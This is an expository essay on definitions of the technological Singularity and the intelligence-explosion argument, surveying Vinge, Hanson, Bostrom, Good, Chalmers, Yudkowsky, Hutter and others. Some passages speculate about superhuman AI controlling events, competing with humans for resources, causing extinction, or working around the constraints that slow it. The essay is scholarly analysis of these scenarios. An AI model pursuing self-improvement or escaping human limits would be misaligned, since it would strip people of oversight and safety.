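In his 1998 replies, Vinge reduced his view to two claims. He said that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that such intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither claim includes a rate of change. He described near-vertical progress as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and said that nothing had to become infinite.

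In the 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He counted both as a Singularity, although the economy might grow no faster during a soft takeoff than at other times. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would give people time to plan and experiment, but in 1998 he expected the transition to be very fast.

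Hanson concluded on the mailing list that Vinge's Singularity seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of the concept. He objected that this made the concept hard to test, but his summary of the definition is fair. Hanson's arguments about growth rates count against Vinge's forecast of what superhuman minds would do, but they cannot show that nobody will create such minds.

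Vinge also saw acceleration as a cause of the Singularity. He expected rapidly improving hardware to make greater-than-human minds possible. If it did not, he expected only a "glut of technical riches." Designers would be unable to automate the design of better hardware, so performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s and progress would come to an end. People would still have some very powerful machines, and signal processing might be so good that digital devices seemed analog. But nothing would wake up, and the result would be much like the future Stent had predicted.

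In the 1998 debate, Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, raised the harder case of a world with nanotechnology (machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by the standards of the time but no Singularity, because people would still have to solve enormous design problems. Vinge agreed, and thought progress as a whole would eventually level off. Such a world might meet the loose technological-asymptote definition for as long as people could not keep up with the changes, but it would not meet Vinge's.

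### The prediction horizon

Vinge's claim about prediction grew out of a problem in science fiction. Authors who tried to work out the future in detail could once place the unknowable millions of years away. By the 1980s, he wrote, their most careful extrapolations showed it arriving soon, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

The argument that humans cannot foresee events after the Singularity has three steps. To predict exactly what someone will decide, you must be able to reproduce their reasoning, or at least its results. Humans could not do this for a mind much greater than their own. Therefore, if such minds come to control events, humans cannot foresee those events. Chess illustrates the first step, since anyone who could predict a grandmaster's every move could play as well as the grandmaster. But Yudkowsky has also used chess to show a limit of the argument. A weak player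 who can't predict any of a champion's moves can still predict that the champion will win, because they know what the champion is trying to do.

Most of the thirteen commentators accepted that superhuman minds were possible. Vinge noticed that they most often criticized his claim that such minds would be unknowable, whereas in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine.

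Hanson rejected the comparison of a human facing a superhuman mind to a goldfish facing a human. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have sciences of mind, such as psychology and computer science, so they can understand much about minds more capable than their own. This might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think they could not be explained to humans. He also pointed out that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. In his view, the future becomes gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction is impossible.

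Damien Sullivan went further and compared people to general-purpose computers, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The weakness of this reply is that the computation may take a person too long. Working with pencil and paper at one operation per second, a person would need about 32 million years to do what a computer performing 10^15 operations per second does in one second. A person who could eventually understand a decision might therefore still be unable to predict it before it happens. Hanson's argument has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a person might understand a mind's general nature without knowing its next decision.

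Finney considered what less capable creatures can predict. Butterflies don't know what people are thinking, but they avoid large animals, some of which would catch them. Lice and cockroaches know even less about human affairs, yet they live very successfully among humans. He concluded that people might likewise predict some of the behaviour of superhuman minds, at a level of detail people can understand. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that even an uncertain prediction is useful if it identifies some futures as more probable than others, and that known physical limits already rule some out, such as those with faster-than-light signals. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that no intelligence could reach.

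Bostrom argued that people could use a superintelligence's values to predict the outcome. Such a mind would have great power to make the world fit its goals, and its creators could influence those goals. An observer who knew the values of the people likely to build it could therefore narrow the future to a few "tracks", each leading toward the state that best satisfied some set of values. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, almost regardless of its goals.

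This is the same kind of prediction as expecting a chess champion to win, and it depends on knowing the goal. Bostrom recognised that the builders might make a serious mistake and create a mind with values they had not intended, in which case knowing the builders' values would not help. He also admitted that someone who knew the mind's goal might still be unable to predict the details. They could know that it wanted to maximise pleasure, for example, without knowing what arrangement of matter would do that. His argument therefore shows that prediction is possible under certain conditions, but not that people will meet them.

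His other, practical objection was that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer toward one version over another, because no present action would have a foreseeable effect. Vinge himself assumes the opposite in his paper. He discusses human extinction as one possible result, and he compares the Singularity to an avalanche that people cannot stop but can influence through the way they start it. They can use that influence deliberately only if they can foresee some effects of their actions.

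Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. He quoted Sandberg, who compared it to religious believers ending an inquiry by appealing to the will of God. Some of Vinge's admirers scolded people for trying to analyse what lay beyond that point, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them.

Vinge conceded a good deal to Hanson. He had no "killer argument" against him, but his intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He thought the milder claim, that they would be less knowable than anything before, was "still very credible". He had also begun to find a more ordinary picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while unconscious processes handled vast amounts of information. People would recognise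 such a creature as something like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He added that in a soft takeoff, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

The milder claim withstands the objections. It implies that forecasting would be harder, but does not show that it would be impossible. The horizon is better understood as a loss of detail that varies with the question, since physical limits and general goals may remain predictable even when particular decisions are not.

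### What counts as crossing the threshold

The transhuman-intelligence definition avoids the question of how fast technological change must be to count as the Singularity, but it still requires a definition of "more intelligent than any human." Vinge never specified a test for this. He listed symptoms of the Singularity's approach, such as the automation of higher- and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace within months. These symptoms might show that the event is near, but they do not identify when it happens.

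Different readings of the phrase give very different dates, and several of them had already passed when Vinge's critics wrote in 1998.

| What counts as greater than human | Example | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at one difficult task | The chess computer Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov | 1997 |
| Top marks on any written intelligence test | A person with a PhD and a good workstation, by Vinge's estimate | By 1993 |
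| A group that can do what no individual can | Firms and markets | Centuries ago |
| A human-like mind that runs much faster | An uploaded brain at high speed | No example by 1998 |
| One mind far better in nearly every field | A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense | No example by 1998 |

The case for counting collectives as greater-than-human intelligence is stronger than it may look. Sullivan argued on the mailing list that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive's decisions draw on far more prior thinking than any individual could do. He wrote that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity had already happened. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had said much the same about the Metaman version. Vinge cannot easily reject such examples outright, because one of his four routes is a network that includes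 its users. He credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early internet discussion system, with keeping the computers of the time running.

He later wondered whether self-awareness is necessary only for intelligences within a limited range of sizes, and he suggested that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for a force of nature. If so, people couldn't use wakefulness as a test for superhuman intelligence, and he couldn't exclude a firm just because it is not awake.

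In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost all fields, among them creative scientific work, wisdom and dealing with other people. He explicitly excluded collectives such as companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and are worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a conversation. This standard is much clearer and much higher than Vinge's. Bostrom nevertheless argued that superhuman AI could arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, close to Vinge's latest date.

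Later philosophers also tended to set a high standard. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), includes in his definition a rapid increase toward intelligence "of far greater than human levels". David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), starts from a formula that requires a specified quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Vinge's definition specifies no quantity. Comparing two minds may not require one if the first is better at everything, but most real comparisons are mixed. An AI might surpass every mathematician at mathematics and still be worse than a child at some ordinary task, so whether it has greater-than-human intelligence depends on how much weight each ability receives.

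The choice of threshold also affects whether the Singularity coincides with the prediction horizon. Read literally, Vinge's definition includes a mind only slightly more intelligent than the best human. But people regularly deal with others somewhat more intelligent than themselves and do not find them unknowable. His goldfish and dog comparisons involve a far larger gap. A slightly superhuman mind could therefore meet the definition years before the horizon appeared, and if further improvement proved difficult, the horizon might never appear.

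The definition must also specify which humans the intelligence is compared with. Michael Lorrey, another member of the mailing list, argued that people who amplify their own intelligence will see further ahead as they do so, and that the Singularity will therefore always lie in the future. Vinge agreed that enhanced people would experience it as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from chimpanzee to human, and he doubted that those who went through it would remain the same people in any ordinary sense. He noted that a child develops from a four-cell embryo, but few people would describe the child as an improved embryo.

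Lorrey's objection works if the standard rises with each improvement to the human mind, because an enhanced person then becomes the new "best human" and amplification can never cross the threshold. Using unenhanced humans as the standard removes this difficulty. Vinge's list of routes requires that standard, since in three of the four the greater minds can be people themselves, or people together with their machines.

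## The intelligence explosion as a feedback loop

A mind only slightly more intelligent than the best human would satisfy Vinge's definition, but most of what people expect from the Singularity depends on minds far more intelligent than that. The standard account of how the first could lead to the second is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design still more intelligent machines.

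The feedback loop gives both definitions a mechanism. Kurzweil's curves show technology accelerating, and the loop gives a specific reason to expect much more acceleration once machines do the research. For Vinge's definition, the loop explains how the first superhuman mind could lead to the far greater minds that would make events impossible for humans to predict. People can also test the mechanism by measuring how much improvement a given amount of research produces.

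### Good's argument

Good had been the chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, according to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He was already describing the loop in 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he turned the idea into a short argument:

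1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Step 1 is only a definition, and few people would dispute step 2. Step 3 is harder to justify, because the earlier steps imply that the machine is a better designer than any human, but not that it can design something better than itself. Chalmers gives the missing argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010). If humans designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. A designer better than any human can design a better machine than that, and so a better machine than itself. Similar reasoning applies to its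 successor.

This argument makes a series of improvements plausible but doesn't establish their size. As in Walsh's example, the gains could shrink so quickly that the total stayed small. The argument also doesn't establish how quickly the improvements would come. If each machine needed fifty years to design the next, the process would be too slow to call an explosion. Good compares the machine with "any man", but large teams design modern computer chips. A machine that outperforms any individual engineer might still be worse at chip design than the whole industry, unless its owners can run many copies of it.

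Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Chalmers and several others quote the passage without this condition. The condition doesn't affect whether the loop would run, but it matters for Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1959 he had thought the result could be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

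### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divides the argument into steps so that opponents have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

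Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but Chalmers allows more time, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest.

Chalmers bases the step from AI to AI+ on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve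 a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers therefore expects that if machine learning produces human-level AI, it will soon produce something better. An opponent would have to argue that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what humans can build.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gain halves every time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

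Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a 10 percent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10 percent. As evidence, he cites the relatively small difference in ability between Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

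Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are fair. The example suggests that returns can be high at one moment, but an intelligence explosion requires them to stay high through a long series of improvements.

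Chalmers has a better answer to people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He replaces intelligence with any ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of it. Programming might be one. If programming ability explodes, abilities that grow along with it will too, but others may not. He finds such growth more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

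Chalmers thought the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen was a lack of motivation, because people or machines might choose not to create more intelligent successors. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would probably not ban the research, since a ban would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

### A model of the returns

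A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the gains. Let R be the total research on AI so far, and let A be the capability of the best AI, measured by how much research it can do in a year. Suppose that

A = R^r

where r is the return on research. Each doubling of R then produces r doublings of A. Once AIs do all the research, R grows at the rate A, so in suitable units

dR/dt = R^r

This is the general growth equation from Sandberg's survey with r as the exponent, so growth is exponential when r = 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when r > 1.

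The doubling times show the same thing. A doubles whenever R grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), which takes time proportional to R^(1−r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the previous one, or about 0.89 times as long when r is 1.2 and 1.19 times as long when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the results are as follows.

| Return on research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to grow about a thousandfold | Time to grow about a millionfold |
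|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 years | 25 years | 164 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |

With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 9.2 years. With r at 0.8, the percentage growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, and capability eventually increases with the fourth power of time. A thousandfold improvement in 25 years would still be an enormous change, so an r below 1 rules out reaching infinity in finite time but not superintelligence.

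When r is above 1, the loop has the same vertical asymptote as the strict technological-asymptote definition, but the two ideas differ about what grows and why. Von Foerster's formula describes growth in the number of people, and Kurzweil's charts show growth in the computing power that a dollar buys. In the feedback loop, the ability of machines to do research grows because machines have taken over the work of improving themselves.

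The model simplifies by assuming that research never has to wait for experiments or new hardware, and that r stays the same however capable the machines become. In reality r would presumably fall as the technology approached its limits, so the practical question is how many doublings would occur before r dropped below 1.

The model also does not distinguish between a smarter AI, a faster AI, and more copies of the same AI, since all three do more research in a year.

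### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put the question in economic terms, without relying on his 1996 halving series. He argued that the key issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use some of its mental work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These allow it to do more mental work, some of which it can reinvest.

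He introduced the idea with the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Whether a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. The reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

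The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without those delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each cycle takes and how much it returns.

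Yudkowsky said he did not intend this as an argument by analogy. His k also differs from r in the model above. A reaction with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, however large k is, while an r above 1 means the growth rate itself keeps rising.

He labeled three possible futures by their values of k. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for each further step. An AI that invests work w in improving itself then gains only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Engineers might build an AI as able as von Neumann, but it would accomplish less than he did because earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

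In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy already contains billions of intelligent people who reinvest what they produce, and it has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, no single AI would contribute more than a small part of the total. As AIs became cheaper and did more of the work, growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy was doubling every one to twelve months.

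In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the cycle is short. An AI would first rewrite its own software or obtain more existing computers, since neither requires a new chip factory. By the time these improvements ran out, it might be intelligent enough to design much better hardware and find a quick way to make it.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. He argued that natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving an already capable brain was not exponentially harder. He also noted that humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

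The evolutionary evidence makes a fizzle less likely, but it does not establish an explosion. It shows that natural selection was not running out of improvements at the human level, whereas the feedback loop depends on what improvements engineers can find. Yudkowsky called his own summary of the evidence "incredibly oversimplified". The second point is stronger because it rests on a real difference between AIs and people, although nobody knows how large the returns on modifying a mind would be.

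### Faster minds and better minds

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computing resources, and an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He reserves "singularity" for a quantity that changes infinitely in a finite time. Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence, and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with making the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. In principle, either explosion could happen without the other.

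Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world. If engineers double the speed of everything in that world, the inhabitants notice no difference, because their clocks speed up along with their thoughts. People watching from outside see the society speed up until they can follow it only by recording events and playing them back slowly, which puts them further and further behind.

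Outside observers might not recognise what they saw as intelligence. Efficient programs would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the inhabitants nor the outside observers experience one.

One answer is that people can measure intelligence by its results. They can check a mathematical proof or test a new drug without understanding how its inventor thought of it. If the virtual society solved problems that its original members could never have solved in any amount of time, it would have become more intelligent, even if no one felt the change. If it only solved the old kinds of problem sooner, outsiders would see a speed explosion. Vinge's strong and weak superhumanity differ in the same way.

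The two processes can also reinforce each other. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years by its own clock to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this could continue forever, both speed and intelligence would exceed any finite level within four calendar years. If speed stayed constant, each 10 percent gain would take two years, and a hundredfold increase in intelligence would take 98.

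Hutter also distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, which converts more and more matter into computers. People could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, but an outward one would compete with them for resources.

### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops by which part of AI development is automated. AI can write better AI software, design better chips and, together with robots, build more chips. They expect software research to be automated first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the necessary data. Chip production would probably come last, since it involves everything from mining to running factories.

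The loops would add to one another, so the authors describe three types of explosion. They measure the room for growth in effective compute, computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
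| AI-technology | AI research and chip technology | Many months to produce new chips | About 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | All of the above, plus chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | 10^23 times |

These figures are very rough, and the probabilities ignore human obstacles such as regulation. A loop passes their test for acceleration if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, which in the model above means that r is greater than 1.

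For software, Davidson and Houlden estimate that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of output (r = 1.2), with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate implies an explosion, but the range is too wide to settle whether one would occur. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 3.6, output in the formula reaches infinity in about two and a half years. If r is 0.4, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 11,000 years.

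The argument for the full-stack loop relies less on such estimates. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. That gives a return of 1, as long as raw materials don't become much harder to obtain. Any improvement in the robots' design would raise the return above 1.

Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months. But these delays need not prevent a large explosion. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the thirteenth doubling takes exactly three months, the time needed to train one model. By the start of that doubling, almost seven years in, capability has already grown about 4,000-fold. Training delays could then keep capability from growing to infinity, but only after this growth.

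Davidson and colleagues also count very fast progress as an intelligence explosion, even if it does not keep accelerating. Replacing human researchers with AIs could cause a single large increase in the speed of progress, after which the speed might stay constant. Their claim is therefore weaker than Good's, and easier to satisfy than any claim that progress will approach an asymptote.

### When the easy improvements run out

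In the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, Hanson asked readers to imagine an engineer trying to make itself 1 percent smarter. If the task stays equally hard as the engineer gets smarter, each improvement takes less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But a sensible engineer would start with the easiest improvements, so the remaining ones would be harder.

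He gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so additional years eventually add less. Factory workers become more productive with practice, but their progress slows, typically following a power law. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers helped engineers design chips, but chips did not improve any faster, because the design problems became harder as engineers became more capable.

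Thorstad has since added more systematic evidence. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Economists have also found that the research needed to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than in the people studying it.

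He and Hanson are right that improvements usually become harder, but this is compatible with an intelligence explosion. In the model, the research needed for each further 1 percent improvement is proportional to R, so it rises for every value of r, including values above 1. A power law like the one Hanson mentions for factory workers has the same form as A = R^r. Whether an explosion occurs depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

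The history of Moore's law shows how both can be true. An eighteenfold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors doubled every two years, or about 21 times. Each doubling of research thus produced about five doublings of transistors, which matches Davidson and colleagues' historical figure for computing power per dollar. If AIs had been doing the research, and twice as much computing power had let them do twice as much of it, a return of 5 would have been far more than enough for an explosion.

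Thorstad's evidence is more damaging to Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of improving it. In one version of his model, the effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence I, and the difficulty is proportional to 1/I. Growth is then proportional to I², which is the hyperbolic equation. To justify the falling difficulty, Bostrom assumes that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad replies that the effort was not even roughly constant.

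That removes Bostrom's justification for the hyperbolic equation, but a finite-time explosion doesn't require constant effort to produce exponential improvement. Under that assumption, each doubling of capability would need no more research than the last. With r at 1.2, each doubling requires about 1.8 times as much research as the previous one, and the formula still reaches infinity in finite time.

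Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that advocates have not provided it. This applies most strongly to the claim that accelerating growth will continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. The evidence on r comes from particular fields over limited periods, so it is a weak guide to whether the return would stay above 1 for that long. The claim that there will be a shorter burst of rapid progress requires much less evidence, but such a burst might end well below superintelligence.

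### Experiments and slow collaborators

Max More worried less that a fast mind would run out of ideas than that it would still depend on money, experiments and slower people. In 1998 he accepted that a superintelligence should find it easier than humans do to create something even better, but he thought the improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. He noted that companies had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines.

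Thorstad makes a similar point mathematically: a single step that resists improvement is enough to hold back the loop. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of 100 already makes the whole about 9.2 times as fast, so further increases add little.

This is a good argument against infinite growth but a weaker one against a large acceleration. Research that runs ten times as fast would complete a decade's work in a year. The slow tenth might also shrink, since an AI using its time well would concentrate on whatever was holding it back. Yudkowsky makes this point by contrasting an intelligent agent with the nuclear reactor, where the uranium does not try to push out the control rod that is slowing the reaction. Still, getting around an obstacle may take time,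 and some limits will be unavoidable.

More's examples also concern different parts of the process. Companies that adopt new products slowly would delay the effects on everyday life, but they wouldn't necessarily delay an AI laboratory that is improving its own software. Waiting for experiments slows the loop directly. Software experiments are computer runs, so they are limited mainly by access to computers, while chip research also needs physical tests and factory changes. More's objection is therefore much stronger against an AI-technology or full-stack explosion than against a software explosion.

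### Whether more computing means more intelligence

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvement in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

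The result depends partly on the units, as it did with Elo ratings. Chalmers acknowledges that his own argument has the same problem. If it works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore asks for a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by "much more intelligent", but there is no agreed measure of this kind.

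The useful measure for the feedback loop is how much research a system can do. Even if doubling the computing power makes each AI only slightly more intelligent, it lets the owner run twice as many. Davidson and colleagues compare this to hiring more researchers. Total research can then grow as fast as computing power even when individual intelligence does not, although some of the gain will be lost if the researchers duplicate work or have to wait for one another's results.

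This answers Thorstad's objection to rapid technological progress, but only by describing something different from Good's intelligence explosion. A laboratory could run millions of human-level AIs and make discoveries very quickly, even if none of the AIs were more intelligent than its best human scientist. To reach superintelligence, the AIs would still have to discover how to build a better mind, and More doubted that faster thinking alone would be enough.

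## Why the two definitions lead people to argue past each other

People could agree about everything that happened in a laboratory of fast, human-level AIs and still disagree about whether the Singularity had started. In 1998 Hanson tried to avoid this kind of confusion by getting everyone to discuss one person's version of the idea, but he failed, and the participants left a detailed record of why.

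### The 1998 debate

Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it critically. He therefore asked 34 people to comment only on Vinge's concept, and 13 of them commented.

More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology about using technology to change human beings, reprint several of the comments. Bostrom's begins by separating three things that the word might refer to:

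- Verticality: "A point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great."
- Superintelligence: "The creation of superhuman artificial intelligence."
- Unpredictability: "A point in time beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Verticality is the loose form of the technological-asymptote definition. Superintelligence is close to the transhuman-intelligence definition but narrower, because it leaves out enhanced people. Unpredictability is an extreme version of the prediction horizon.

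Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, but he couldn't tell which were part of the definition. Suppose that superhuman AI arrives and technology advances extremely fast, but people can still predict a good deal. Then either there was no Singularity, because unpredictability is part of the definition, or there was one and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but he wanted it answered so that people would not talk past one another.

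In an online discussion in September 1997, Dan Clemmensen defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, and said he was following Vinge. Bostrom replied that, by this definition, whether the Singularity occurred would depend on the observer. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the Singularity would not occur for him, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded.

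Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the event "the Spike", gave a different list, taken from Sandberg. It included the "inflexion point", where progress is fastest and starts to slow. In the "Transcension", people become something more than human, by augmentation or uploading. The "Wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens.

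Only the prediction horizon appears on both lists, and Sandberg's version is milder because he says "not much" can be predicted beyond it, while Bostrom says "nothing" can. Sandberg's Transcension is something that happens to people, whereas Bostrom's Superintelligence is a machine. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of his three ideas, partly because many people see it as an all-powerful destiny and feel helpless.

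Vinge responded by reducing his position to two statements, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that it would make progress harder to understand. On 16 September he told the mailing list that they did not restrict what the world would be like afterwards. Hanson gave up 33 minutes later, writing "O.K. Uncle" in a message included in the selected posts by Finney and colleagues. He had wrongly assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention.

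Hanson had also been arguing with Yudkowsky, who considered Vinge's ideas correct but too abstract to check for flaws and offered a more specific model. Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that he himself was asking about "Earth's Singularity", which he thought Vinge had noticed rather than invented.

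Yudkowsky's reply would be reasonable if everyone could already observe the Singularity. Astronomers can disagree about what a comet is made of and still know they are discussing the same comet. But nobody could observe the Singularity in 1998, so only a definition could ensure that two people were discussing the same event.

Three years later, on 31 July 2001, Michael Butler quoted both definitions in a message to the Extropians' list. His own working definition of a singularity had been the time when "everything seems to be happening at once" and the rate of change becomes incalculable. J. R. Molloy had replied that Yudkowsky put it at the point when AI exceeds the intelligence of the smartest humans. Butler answered that a superintelligence does not have to be an AI. He added that some unknown limit on intelligence, comparable to the speed of light, might make change level off in an S-curve.

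Butler's remark about a limit counts against a Singularity as he defined it, because change that levels off early might never become incalculable. It would count against one as Molloy defined it only if the limit were no higher than the smartest human's intelligence. Butler did not mention this difference.

### Four possible futures

One way to compare the definitions is to treat fast change and superhuman minds as separate questions. There are then four possible futures.

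| Future | Example | Technological-asymptote definition (loose form) | Transhuman-intelligence definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast change and superhuman minds | Superintelligent machines do all research, and the economy doubles every few weeks | Singularity | Singularity |
| Fast change without superhuman minds | People have nanotechnology but no superintelligence | Singularity, if people cannot keep up | No Singularity |
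| Superhuman minds without fast change | A soft takeoff lasting a century | No Singularity | Singularity |
| Neither | Progress levels off | No Singularity | No Singularity |

Under the strict form of the technological-asymptote definition, none of these futures contains a Singularity, because nothing becomes infinite.

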